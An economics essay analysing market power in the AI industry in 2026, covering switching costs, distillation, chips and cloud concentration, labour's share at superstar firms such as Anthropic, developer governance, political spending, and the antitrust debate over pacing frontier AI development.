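There is little evidence on customers leaving. Sacra reports that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. A customer whose business depends on AI can therefore switch developers, and it has a reason to when its developer enters its market. Large customers also have some bargaining power, since the top five accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

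Big companies seem slower to switch models. 许 reports that about 20% of third-quarter revenue still came from older models, which Jordan Nanos of the research firm SemiAnalysis attributes to large companies having to certify a model internally before using it. If moving from one Claude model to the next takes months of checks, moving to another developer probably takes at least as long.

So far, contracts keep few customers from leaving. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year deals with minimum spending they cannot cancel. Its revenue under contract but not yet earned rose from $10.8 billion in June to $13.8 billion in September, which is less than one quarter's revenue and a slower rise than that of revenue itself. Much faster growth in this backlog would mean that customers were giving up some of their freedom to leave.

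### Distillation as a way to catch up

Followers can also catch up through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek described training small models on about 800,000 examples, most of which it had generated with its own R1 model. One of these small models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems from a mathematics competition, compared with 47% for a model of the same size that learned by trial and error.

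Distillation is cheap compared with frontier research. At GPT-6.2 Astra's list price of $40 per million output tokens, 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $160,000. A developer could hardly charge enough to discourage distillation without losing ordinary customers, so developers restrict it in other ways. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers, in their terms, from using outputs to build competing models. OpenAI has also hidden its reasoning models' full chains of thought since 2024, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

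On their own, these restrictions are weak evidence of entrenchment, because an efficient leader also needs time to earn back its training costs. But if followers take much longer to catch up after they are imposed, and leaders raise prices without improving their models any faster, the restrictions protect the leaders' position more than they reward research.

Distillation could also help explain why customers avoid some open models that score well. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the models' answers were nearly as good as ChatGPT's, but the models had closed little of the gap on tasks the training examples did not cover. The methods have since improved, as DeepSeek's results show, but a follower that relies on distillation may still match a leader on familiar tests sooner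 than in everyday work.

### Who controls the things a model needs

A rival with an equally good model may still fail if it lacks compute or a way to reach customers. The economist David Teece called such resources complementary assets in 1986. His best-known example is EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner but lost the market to companies such as General Electric, which already sold and serviced hospital equipment. Teece argued that who profits from an invention depends on how easy it is to copy and who controls the complementary assets.

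| | Complements are easy to obtain | A few companies control them |
|---|---|---|
| The invention is easy to copy | Customers gain most | Owners of the complements gain most |
| The invention is hard to copy | The inventor gains most | The inventor and the owners bargain |

In *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Krieger and Abhishek Nagaraj applied this reasoning to generative AI. They expected tight control of complementary assets to produce a concentrated market in which newcomers play subordinate roles, and they proposed shared access to those assets as a remedy. They also thought that open models might depend on a "rogue" technology giant that used openness against other giants.

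Anthropic's success partly contradicts the claim that incumbents are entrenched. The company was founded in 2021 and overtook OpenAI in sales while renting most of its compute. But it spends more than half of its revenue on compute, and it depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft to reach many of its customers. A newcomer can evidently become the largest seller and still leave much of the profit to the companies that supply its compute and distribution.

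Google faces less of this problem because it has its own chips and, as Sacra points out, can build Gemini into Search, Android and Chrome. If Gemini gained customers while it was clearly worse than its rivals, control of distribution would be a likely reason. Many of the most-used open models now come from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, rather than from a large company breaking ranks, as had been hoped. Running these models still depends on access to chips.

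### Chips, cloud and models

In 2026, the OECD found that models were improving, falling in price and frequently displacing one another, but it expected risks to competition to grow throughout the industry, especially in chips and cloud services. In its view, open models reduce those risks but can also draw customers into one company's wider set of products. It added that concern about cybersecurity could make customers more reluctant to switch and favour large companies that sell AI and security together.

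Its evidence of competition, which consists of measurements such as how long a model stays at the frontier, is stronger than its evidence of entrenchment. The evidence of entrenchment is mostly a list of features, such as high fixed costs and economies of scale, that would also be present if the leaders were simply efficient. Applying the five tests to each layer gives a more specific picture.

| Test | Chips | Cloud | Models |
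|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership and profit | Nvidia still leads, with a gross margin near 75% | Amazon, Microsoft and Google still lead | The revenue leader changed in 2026 |
| Entry | Google and Amazon are starting to sell their chips more widely | Specialists have won large contracts | Many entrants, with a small but growing share of spending |
| Catching up | Google's chips are good enough for frontier developers | No common measure | About three to six months on benchmarks in 2025 |
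| Switching | Possible for the largest buyers | Rare | Frequent between models, unclear between developers |
| Investment | Growing more slowly than revenue | Growing very quickly | A large share of revenue |

The evidence suggests that Nvidia, the leader in chips, has better products but is also partly protected from competition. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD, according to 许, so a buyer with enough skilled engineers does not have to depend on Nvidia. Smaller buyers rely more on software written for Nvidia's chips, which the OECD lists among the risks to competition. Nvidia's operating expenses, which are mostly research, grew by about 59% in the year to October 2026 while its revenue doubled. That gap would be worrying in a mature industry, but a company can hardly expand its research staff as fast as a shortage can raise its sales.

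The cloud shows the clearest signs of entrenchment. After a long investigation, the UK's CMA concluded in July 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched provider in a year. It identified fees for moving data and technical differences between clouds as obstacles, so customers probably don't stay only because they are satisfied. Investment suggests efficiency instead. The five largest American technology firms made $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. In theory, leaders can build capacity to discourage entrants, but then some of it should stand idle, and compute is scarce. Specialists such as CoreWeave can also enter the market by serving new AI customers, who have no old systems to move.

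The market for models comes closest to the pattern that efficiency would produce. Leaders lose ground when their products disappoint, and Azhar (2026) observes in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that new models seem to drive Anthropic's growth. This result is most certain for programmers and start-ups, who can compare models and switch between them quickly. It is much less certain for large companies that have spent months certifying one developer's models, and Anthropic's published figures do not show these companies' departures separately from other customers' growth.

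## Superstar firms and labour's share of income

A firm that wins customers by being better can still change how an industry's income is divided between workers and owners. Labour's share is the part of value added (a firm's revenue minus what it buys from other firms) that workers receive as pay. It has fallen in most rich countries since the 1980s. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) attributes much of the fall in the United States to superstar firms, which are highly productive and take a large share of their industry's sales while employing relatively few people.

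### Why labour's share can fall when no firm changes

The paper's model uses the production approach's formula, with labour as the input and value added in place of revenue:

labour share = θ / markup

If labour's output elasticity θ is 0.6, a firm with a markup of 1.2 pays workers 50% of its value added, and a firm with a markup of 2 pays them 30%. The most productive firms have lower costs, charge less and sell more, but they do not pass on all of their cost advantage, so they tend to have higher markups and lower labour shares.

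Suppose customers become better at comparing prices and quality, perhaps because they can shop online. Sales then move from the ordinary firm A to the more productive firm B.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share of each firm | 50% | 30% | – |
| Value added before | $50 billion | $50 billion | $100 billion |
| Pay before | $25 billion | $15 billion | $40 billion (40%) |
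| Value added after | $20 billion | $80 billion | $100 billion |
| Pay after | $10 billion | $24 billion | $34 billion (34%) |

Labour's share of the industry's income falls by six percentage points, even though labour's share within each firm has not changed. Total pay does not have to fall. If the better firm's success expanded the industry to $150 billion, workers would receive $51 billion.

The example leaves out that tougher competition also forces firms to lower their markups, which raises each firm's labour share. If the markups fell to 1.1 and 1.8, the labour shares would rise to about 55% and 33%. The industry's share would still fall, to 38%, if B ended up with 80% of the market, but it would rise to 42% if B reached only 60%. Autor and colleagues show that the industry's share falls only if productivity is very unequal across firms, with a few far ahead of the rest. They turned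 to data because one cannot tell from theory alone whether productivity is that unequal.

### Splitting the change into its parts

An industry's labour share S is the average of its firms' labour shares S_i, weighted by each firm's share of value added ω_i. It can also be written as

S = S̄ + Σ (ω_i − ω̄) × (S_i − S̄)

where S̄ and ω̄ are simple averages that count every firm equally. The second term is negative when large firms have low labour shares. For an industry in which no firm enters or leaves,

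change in S = change in S̄ + change in Σ (ω_i − ω̄) × (S_i − S̄)

The first part is the change within the typical firm, and economists call the second part reallocation. In the example, S̄ stays at 40% and the second term goes from zero to minus six points, so reallocation accounts for the whole fall. Two more terms account for firms that close and firms that open, based on whether their labour shares are above or below those of surviving firms.

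Autor and colleagues applied this method to the US Economic Census from 1982 to 2012, which covers six sectors with about 80% of employment and GDP. In manufacturing, the only sector with data on value added, payroll's share of value added fell by 16.1 percentage points. Reallocation among surviving firms contributed 13.2 points of this fall and the change within the average survivor contributed 2.9, while the effects of closures and new firms cancelled out.

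For the other sectors, the researchers used payroll as a share of sales. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| Sector | Average surviving firm | Reallocation | Closures | New firms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | −1.7 | −4.5 | −4.9 | +4.5 | −6.7 |
| Retail | +4.4 | −5.4 | −1.1 | +1.3 | −0.9 |
| Wholesale | +4.7 | −4.6 | −2.0 | +1.8 | −0.1 |
| Services | +1.7 | −0.8 | +1.6 | −2.3 | +0.2 |
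| Utilities and transport (from 1992) | +0.4 | −3.3 | +0.4 | +0.7 | −1.8 |
| Finance (from 1992) | +4.9 | −0.8 | −2.9 | +2.0 | +3.3 |

Reallocation lowered the ratio in every sector. Outside manufacturing, the average firm's ratio rose, as it does in the model when competition gets tougher. In retail and wholesale the two effects nearly cancelled, so superstar firms can gain a lot of market share without much change in the overall ratio.

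Labour's share also fell most in the industries where concentration rose most. In manufacturing, when the four largest firms' share of an industry's sales rose by ten percentage points over five years, payroll's share of value added fell by about 1.5 percentage points on average. The link was almost twice as strong in high-tech industries. It disappeared when the researchers measured concentration by employment instead of sales, as would be expected if the leading firms gain sales without hiring in proportion.

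The word "reallocation" can mislead, however. Suppose B keeps 80% of the market but its labour share falls from 30% to 20%, while A's rises from 50% to 60%. The simple average is still 40%, so the method attributes the industry's six-point fall to reallocation, although no sales have moved. Matthias Kehrig and Nicolas Vincent found in *The Micro-Level Anatomy of the Labor Share Decline* (2021) that value added had shifted towards factories whose labour shares fell as they grew, rather than towards ones that already had low shares. These low shares typically lasted only five to eight years. These findings weaken the claim that a fixed group of superstars is taking over, but not the finding that the typical firm's labour share changed little.

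### What revenue per employee leaves out

Anthropic looks like an extreme example of a superstar firm. Its revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in the year ending September 2025 to over $6.6 million a year later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Lorica sees this as a sign of what an "AI-native company" can look like.

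Anthropic pays much of that revenue to suppliers. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $3.2 million for each of its 5,300 employees. Per employee, it spent $1.9 million on compute, $0.3 million on pay and $1.1 million on other costs, which left a loss of about $0.1 million.

Revenue per employee also depends on where one company ends and the next begins. Suppose a developer with 1,000 employees has revenue of $10 billion and buys $8 billion of compute from a cloud company with 4,000 employees. Its revenue per employee is $10 million. If the two companies merge and the cloud company has no other customers, revenue is still $10 billion but there are now 5,000 employees, so the figure drops to $2 million even though nobody has become less productive. For the same reason, comparing Anthropic's revenue per employee with that of Google, which runs its own data centres, is a poor guide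 to whose staff produce more.

### Labour's share at Anthropic and its suppliers

Subtracting compute costs from revenue gives a better measure. The pay figures below include share-based pay, and the third-quarter figure comes from *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026).

| Anthropic, 2026 | First half | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($ billions) | 16.3 | 17.0 |
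| Compute and infrastructure | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Revenue left after compute | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| Pay | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Pay / revenue | 19% | 10% |
| Pay / revenue left after compute | 43% | 24% |

The adjusted margin that Nolan reports for the third quarter implies about $1.1 billion of share-based pay, which is about two-thirds of what employees earn. A measure based on cash wages would leave this out and put pay at only about 8% of the revenue left after paying for compute.

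These percentages underestimate labour's share, because Anthropic also buys things other than compute. Its remaining costs in the first half of the year were $4.9 billion. If all of that went to other companies, value added was $2.5 billion, less than the pay bill, and investors covered the difference. On the same basis, excluding the $2 billion donation charge, labour's share in the third quarter was a little over half.

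Counting research compute as an investment instead of a running cost changes the result in the other direction. If inference takes 15% of revenue, subtracting only that from first-half revenue leaves $13.8 billion, of which pay is 23%. The same accounting choice affects national statistics. Autor and colleagues cite Dongya Koh and co-authors, who argue that the US labour share would have declined little if statisticians had treated software and research as expenses.

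Whichever definition one uses, Anthropic's labour share fell steeply within a few months, because revenue grew much faster than pay. This change within one firm is closer to what Kehrig and Vincent found in growing factories than to a shift in sales between firms with stable labour shares.

Chip makers' accounts allow a simpler calculation. A company cannot spend more on pay than its total costs, so

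labour's share of value added ≤ 1 − operating margin

At their third-quarter margins, labour's share is at most 20% at SK Hynix and 41% at TSMC. The true shares are much lower because these companies' costs also include materials, power and equipment. For Nvidia, the limit is about 11% if its cost of goods sold consists of purchases and its operating expenses are all pay. When spending moves to AI services from law firms or software consultancies, where pay makes up most of the value added, a good part of it ends up at companies like these. Labour's share of income across the economy can therefore fall even if AI developers pay most of their own value added to staff.

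The decomposition is harder to apply to developers alone, because a labour share is meaningless when value added is negative. OpenAI's value added was negative in the second quarter of 2026 unless its pay bill exceeded its $12.3 billion loss. Pay as a share of sales can always be calculated, but it has the same defect as revenue per employee.

### Shareholders, researchers or suppliers

Anthropic's suppliers clearly earn rents. Anthropic itself had earned little or none by September 2026, but its employees may earn large ones. Kabir puts their average pay at $106,920 a month, or about $1.3 million a year. If the average employee could earn $300,000 outside the AI industry (an invented figure), the remaining $1 million is rent, or about $5 billion a year for the whole staff. For Anthropic this is an ordinary cost, because Meta or OpenAI would pay a similar amount. Measuring rent only from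 company profits therefore misses the rent that scarce researchers receive when developers compete to hire them.

Individual pay packages can be far larger. A researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion left the company in September after a year. When people can take their skills to a competitor, an employer has trouble keeping the profit from their work. But large payments to a few people are weak evidence about the rest of the staff, and we cannot tell from an average how much of Anthropic's pay goes to researchers.

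Employees also have a large claim on future profits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) puts the shares behind their options and restricted stock at $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million per employee, at the $83 offering price. Employees would have to pay about $5.2 billion to exercise the options, and they had not yet met the service condition on the restricted stock. The awards cover 2.8 billion shares, while Amazon has a claim to about 3.5 billion.

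Companies record share awards as pay at their value on the grant date, so most of the later increase never appears in labour's share. That increase is partly a reward for work and partly a return for accepting risky shares instead of cash. An engineer who joined in 2022 has earned much of it as an investor would, whereas a new hire gets shares at today's price. Treating all of the $232.5 billion as wages would therefore greatly overstate what Anthropic has to pay for labour now.

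Outside shareholders have so far gained from rising valuations rather than profits. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic stake in the first quarter of 2026. Those gains reflect rents that investors expect Anthropic to earn later and could disappear if competition keeps its profits low.

Workers can share in suppliers' rents too. In September 2025 SK Hynix agreed with its union to pay 10% of its annual operating profit in bonuses and remove the previous cap. At that rate, the $62.8 billion it earned in the third quarter of 2026 would add about $6.3 billion to the bonus pool, more than three times Anthropic's total pay bill for the quarter.

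### Whether using AI makes large firms larger

AI could also create superstars among the firms that use it. *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk, Alex He and James Hodson, 2024) measures US firms' investment in AI by the share of employees whose résumés show AI skills. At firms where that share grew by one standard deviation more between 2010 and 2018, sales grew about 20% more and employment 18% more. The growth came mainly from new products and was concentrated among firms that were already large. Industries that invested more in AI also became more concentrated.

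Successful firms may simply have had more money to spend on AI. To address this, the researchers used differences in firms' earlier ties to universities that later produced many AI graduates, and the results held up. The study is good evidence that AI helped large firms grow in the 2010s, but not that it lowered labour's share. Sales and employment rose by similar amounts, and the researchers found no clear gain in productivity.

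The 2010s may also be a poor guide to the present. A firm then needed its own data and specialists to use AI, which favoured large firms, whereas a small firm can now buy a frontier model by the token. *AI Adoption, Productivity and Employment* (Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues, 2026) estimates, from a study of more than 12,000 firms, that AI raised labour productivity at European adopters by 4% without reducing employment. However, the gains were still concentrated in medium-sized and large firms, and depended on spending on software, data and training.

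An experiment with small businesses in Kenya suggests that access to AI alone does not close the gap. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave randomly chosen entrepreneurs an AI business adviser built on GPT-4. It made no difference to results on average, but entrepreneurs who had been doing well improved by about 15%, while those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse, apparently because they sought help with harder problems. None of these studies follows firms long enough to show whether AI agents, as opposed to chatbots and earlier tools, make the largest firms larger.

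### Superstars or weaker competition

Simcha Barkai's *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (2020) offers a different explanation for the fall in labour's share. Barkai calculated what American companies needed to pay for their capital, known as the user cost, and subtracted this and workers' pay from value added to find pure profit. Between 1984 and 2014, labour's share and capital's share each fell by about seven percentage points, while the share of pure profit rose by about thirteen. If machines had simply replaced workers, capital's share should have risen. Barkai concluded that higher markups were responsible.

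The result depends on the assumed cost of capital. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman pointed out in 2019 that profit calculated this way moves closely with interest rates and would also have been very high in the 1960s and 1970s. Some of the measured profit may therefore be a return that investors required but the calculation left out.

Even if profits rose, Barkai's finding does not show why. Autor and colleagues regard it as consistent with their own, since superstar firms also have high markups. Thomas Philippon, in *The Great Reversal* (2019), instead blames weaker antitrust enforcement in the United States, which he compares with Europe, where enforcement was stricter. Autor and colleagues reply that concentration and labour's share followed similar trends in Europe, and that the industries becoming more concentrated had faster growth in productivity and innovation. Akimitsu, however,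 cites a study by Gustavo Grullon and co-authors, who found that over three-quarters of US industries had become more concentrated since the late 1990s, with higher margins but no gain in efficiency.

Nvidia fits Barkai's arithmetic well. Even if it used $200 billion of capital (an invented figure) at a 10% return, capital would take only about 6% of its quarterly value added and labour at most 11%, leaving more than 80% as pure profit. But a superstar with much better chips would have the same figures. Demsetz's comparison of leaders with weaker firms is more informative, and it works for labour's share as well as profit, because weaker competition should lower labour's share at ordinary firms too. In the market for models, OpenAI's losses weakly favour the superstar explanation.

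Philippon's method of comparing Europe with the United States will not work for models, because developers charge much the same prices in both places, but it may soon work for cloud services. The EU's Data Act is due to ban charges for switching cloud provider from January 2027. Philippon's explanation would gain support if European customers then start to switch and cloud margins there fall relative to American ones. If margins hold up once the charges are gone and technical obstacles to switching have also fallen, the superstar explanation would look better.

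## What market measures say about control of advanced AI

Market measures show who can charge high prices and who keeps the income. Control of advanced AI also involves the power to decide who may use the most capable models and for what, and the power to get governments to adopt favourable rules. A company can have one of these powers without the others. ASML can charge a great deal for its machines but has no say in how Anthropic trains Claude. DeepSeek handled 38% of OpenRouter's tokens in one week of November 2026, yet it cannot withdraw its models, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running them.

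### Control without sales

Akimitsu reports an HHI of about 1,150 for model usage, but this covers only models that customers can use. Suppose nine developers have equal sales, which gives an HHI of 1,111. One of them then trains a much better model and reserves it for its own staff. The HHI for sales stays at 1,111, but an HHI for access to the best model would be 10,000.

A small lead in capability can matter more than a large market share if the task has a threshold. If a company's defences hold against every public model but fail against a slightly stronger one, the developer of that stronger model could break in, while a rival six months behind could not, however many customers it had. In translation, which has no such threshold, a developer with a slightly better model just gains a few more customers.

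How long one developer has a capability to itself depends on its lead over the next developer, ℓ, and on its delay between internal use and release, d. If the next developer waits d₂ months before releasing its own model, then

months alone = min(ℓ, d)

months until customers get access = min(d, ℓ + d₂)

| Lead (months) | Leader's delay | Follower's delay | Months alone | Months until customers get access |
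|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| 12 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Sales shares could be the same in every row. Each month alone is also worth more if the leader's model speeds up its research.

Measuring control therefore requires figures that developers seldom publish. The best available values are patchy.

| Measure | Available value | Main weakness |
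|---|---|---|
| Developers able to train at the frontier | 8 in April 2026 | Includes developers of small, cheap models |
| Lead over the next developer | Open models 3 to 6 months behind closed ones in 2025 | Does not compare the leading closed developers |
| Delay between internal use and release | About 7 months for GPT-4 | One old case |
| Voting control | 50.1% of general votes for Anthropic's founders | Does not cover the whole board |

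The first value is the OECD's count, and the second comes from Nagle and Yue, who could test only released models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the model's system card, and released it in March 2023. A single release date can also be misleading, since Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to only about 12 partners. Regulators could improve all these figures by requiring developers to report when staff start using a new model and how it scores on a common set of tests.

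### Who has the votes

Voting control is easier to measure because companies that sell shares to the public must disclose it. In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), Lichtenberg explains how Anthropic's five classes of common stock divide money and votes.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of general votes at most | Yes |
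| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes and can win every general vote alone, so the other 49.9% has no power unless the founders disagree. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the single Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as Class A. New share issues cannot dilute the Class F share, and it lapses only when fewer than three founders have remained in the company for 90 days.

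Ownership is a poor guide to control of Anthropic. The founders have about 240 million Class A shares each, which together give them roughly 10% of the company and 50.1% of the votes. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and the same share of the votes. Amazon has a claim to roughly a fifth of Anthropic but almost no votes.

Anthropic's trust limits the founders' control because it elects most of the directors, and the board can replace the chief executive. According to Anthropic's filing, the trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Four of the five trustee seats were filled in October, including one by Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trustees look better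 suited to corporate governance than to AI safety. Control of Anthropic is therefore shared, with the founders in the stronger position as long as they and the employees agree.

A few people also have the deciding votes at other developers. Mark Zuckerberg has about three-fifths of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half at Alphabet. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints the board. An index of sales concentration would be the same if thousands of small shareholders controlled these companies.

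### From profit to politics and back

Economic power can also turn into political power. *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (Zingales, 2017) describes a "Medici vicious circle", named after the family that ruled Florence, in which money buys political power and political power makes more money. Market power gives a firm more to offer politicians, such as credible promises of future jobs, and more to lose if they turn against it. England's East India Company received a 15-year monopoly in 1600 and, with the help of loans and bribes, kept part of it until 1833.

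AI companies fit this pattern only if their market power funds political spending, that spending buys influence, and the influence protects their profits from competitors.

AI developers have money to spend on politics, but little of it needs to come from market power, because they can spend investors' money long before they earn any rent. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI developers, executives and investors to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. That total equals about 0.14% of the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held in September.

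Lobbying costs even less. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts federal lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 61% in a year. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million. The table compares Google's 2014 lobbying spending, which Zingales cites, with half-year figures for the two developers from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

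| Company and period | Lobbying ($ millions) | Revenue ($ billions) | Lobbying per $1 million of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2014 | 16 | 80 | $200 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 3.53 | 16.3 | $217 |
| OpenAI, first half of 2026 | 2.22 | 12.4 | $179 |

Companies that spend little on political influence may still have a lot of it. Zingales suggests that they may need little money because the public is poorly organised, or because officials already hope to work for them. He therefore recommends looking at what companies get instead of what they spend. For example, he cites a study by Thomas Lambert, which found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement action against banks that lobbied.

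The midterms are weak evidence that money buys influence. AI groups spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

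The two networks opposed each other in a New York primary over the candidacy of Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's RAISE Act on AI safety. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, so neither side clearly got the policy it wanted. Leading the Future's allies then spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, the most they spent on any close general-election race, and the candidate lost.

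Win rates are a poor measure of how election spending affects results. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*, White (2026) shows that Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network with a claimed success rate of about 92%, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Losses can mislead too, since donors spend most where their candidate is in trouble. Republicans also did badly across the country, which Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes partly to anger over data centres. Estimating the money's effect would require a comparison with similar races in which the groups did not spend.

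Policy results are mixed as well. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, a step much of the industry wanted. The Campaign Legal Center argues that AI companies' earlier gifts to the incoming administration had bought influence. The administration may have favoured light regulation anyway. However, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating AI companies one day after their leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House (Ruberry 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). It later sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic (Curi 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*).

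There is even less evidence that political influence protects AI developers from competition. Overriding state laws would lower costs for new developers as well as established ones. The circle that Zingales describes requires rules that hurt rivals more than leaders, and critics suspect that proposals to slow AI down would have this effect.

### The dispute over pacing

Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government in July 2026 for tools to slow AI if necessary. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, though he opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed legislation for frontier developers that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies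 and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Regulatory capture means an industry gets rules that serve its own interests instead of the public's. A rule can have that effect even if its supporters are sincere. Testing that costs every developer $50 million a year would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but half the revenue of a developer with sales of $100 million. Exempting small developers would remove most of the larger developers' advantage.

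A slowdown could also increase profits directly. In the earlier example of a contest between three equal developers, customers pay $60 billion a year above the cost of inference.

| | Training budget of each | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | $20 billion | $0 |
| All three halve their budgets | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| One secretly spends $20 billion, the others $10 billion | $20 billion / $10 billion | $15 billion / $2 billion |

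If customers keep paying the same amount for slower improvement, the agreement turns $30 billion of training spending into profit. Each developer also has a reason to cheat, so even a slowdown meant only for safety would need outside inspection, just as a cartel would need to police its members. It is therefore hard to infer a company's motives from its support for a joint slowdown. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but would adopt the other measures only if the whole industry did. Both a company seeking monopoly profits and one that feared losing to a less careful rival would take that position.

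The details of Amodei's plan are better evidence. A waiting period before internal use would most burden the developer with the strongest internal model, so it would narrow a leader's advantage. A power to block training above a fixed level of capability could widen that advantage if the leader had already passed that level. The charge of capture is therefore plausible for some parts of the plan but weak for the waiting period. It would be stronger if Anthropic lobbied for an exemption that covered its existing models but not its rivals' next ones.

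### Agreements to slow down under competition law

The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Developers may each decide to slow down, even at about the same time, but agreeing with each other to do so is legally risky. In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow development. The plaintiffs claim that this could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

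Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint draws on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company would not wait for one. These statements may not be enough, because the US Supreme Court ruled in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs must allege facts suggesting an agreement, and that similar behaviour is not sufficient by itself.

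If AI developers agreed to delay new models because racing is dangerous, they would find it difficult to defend the agreement on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because courts applying the Sherman Act may not decide that competition itself is undesirable. The developers' argument looks similar. Sharing information about security flaws or developing a common test is easier to defend, since it can improve products without limiting what anyone sells.

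AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose a different structure for safety talks. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than this debate suggests. For example, companies can ask the Justice Department to review a planned agreement in advance. The debate over whether such cooperation needed special protection continued in mid-November in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

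Legislation would avoid most of the problem. Companies that obey a law requiring them to wait have not made a private agreement. The Supreme Court has also protected joint lobbying for new laws since 1961, even when the lobbyists hope to hurt competitors. An exemption for private agreements seems worse, because the companies would set the pace themselves and could keep the savings.

### Whether fewer developers are safer

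Fewer developers are easier to oversee. METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic for one assessment, so a single team would take 88 weeks to do the same at eight developers. Fewer developers can also reach agreement more easily, since three form three pairs that must trust each other, whereas eight form 28. Each additional developer could also make a serious mistake. If each had an independent 1% chance of a disaster in a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one disaster that year would be 3.0% with three developers and 7.7% with eight.

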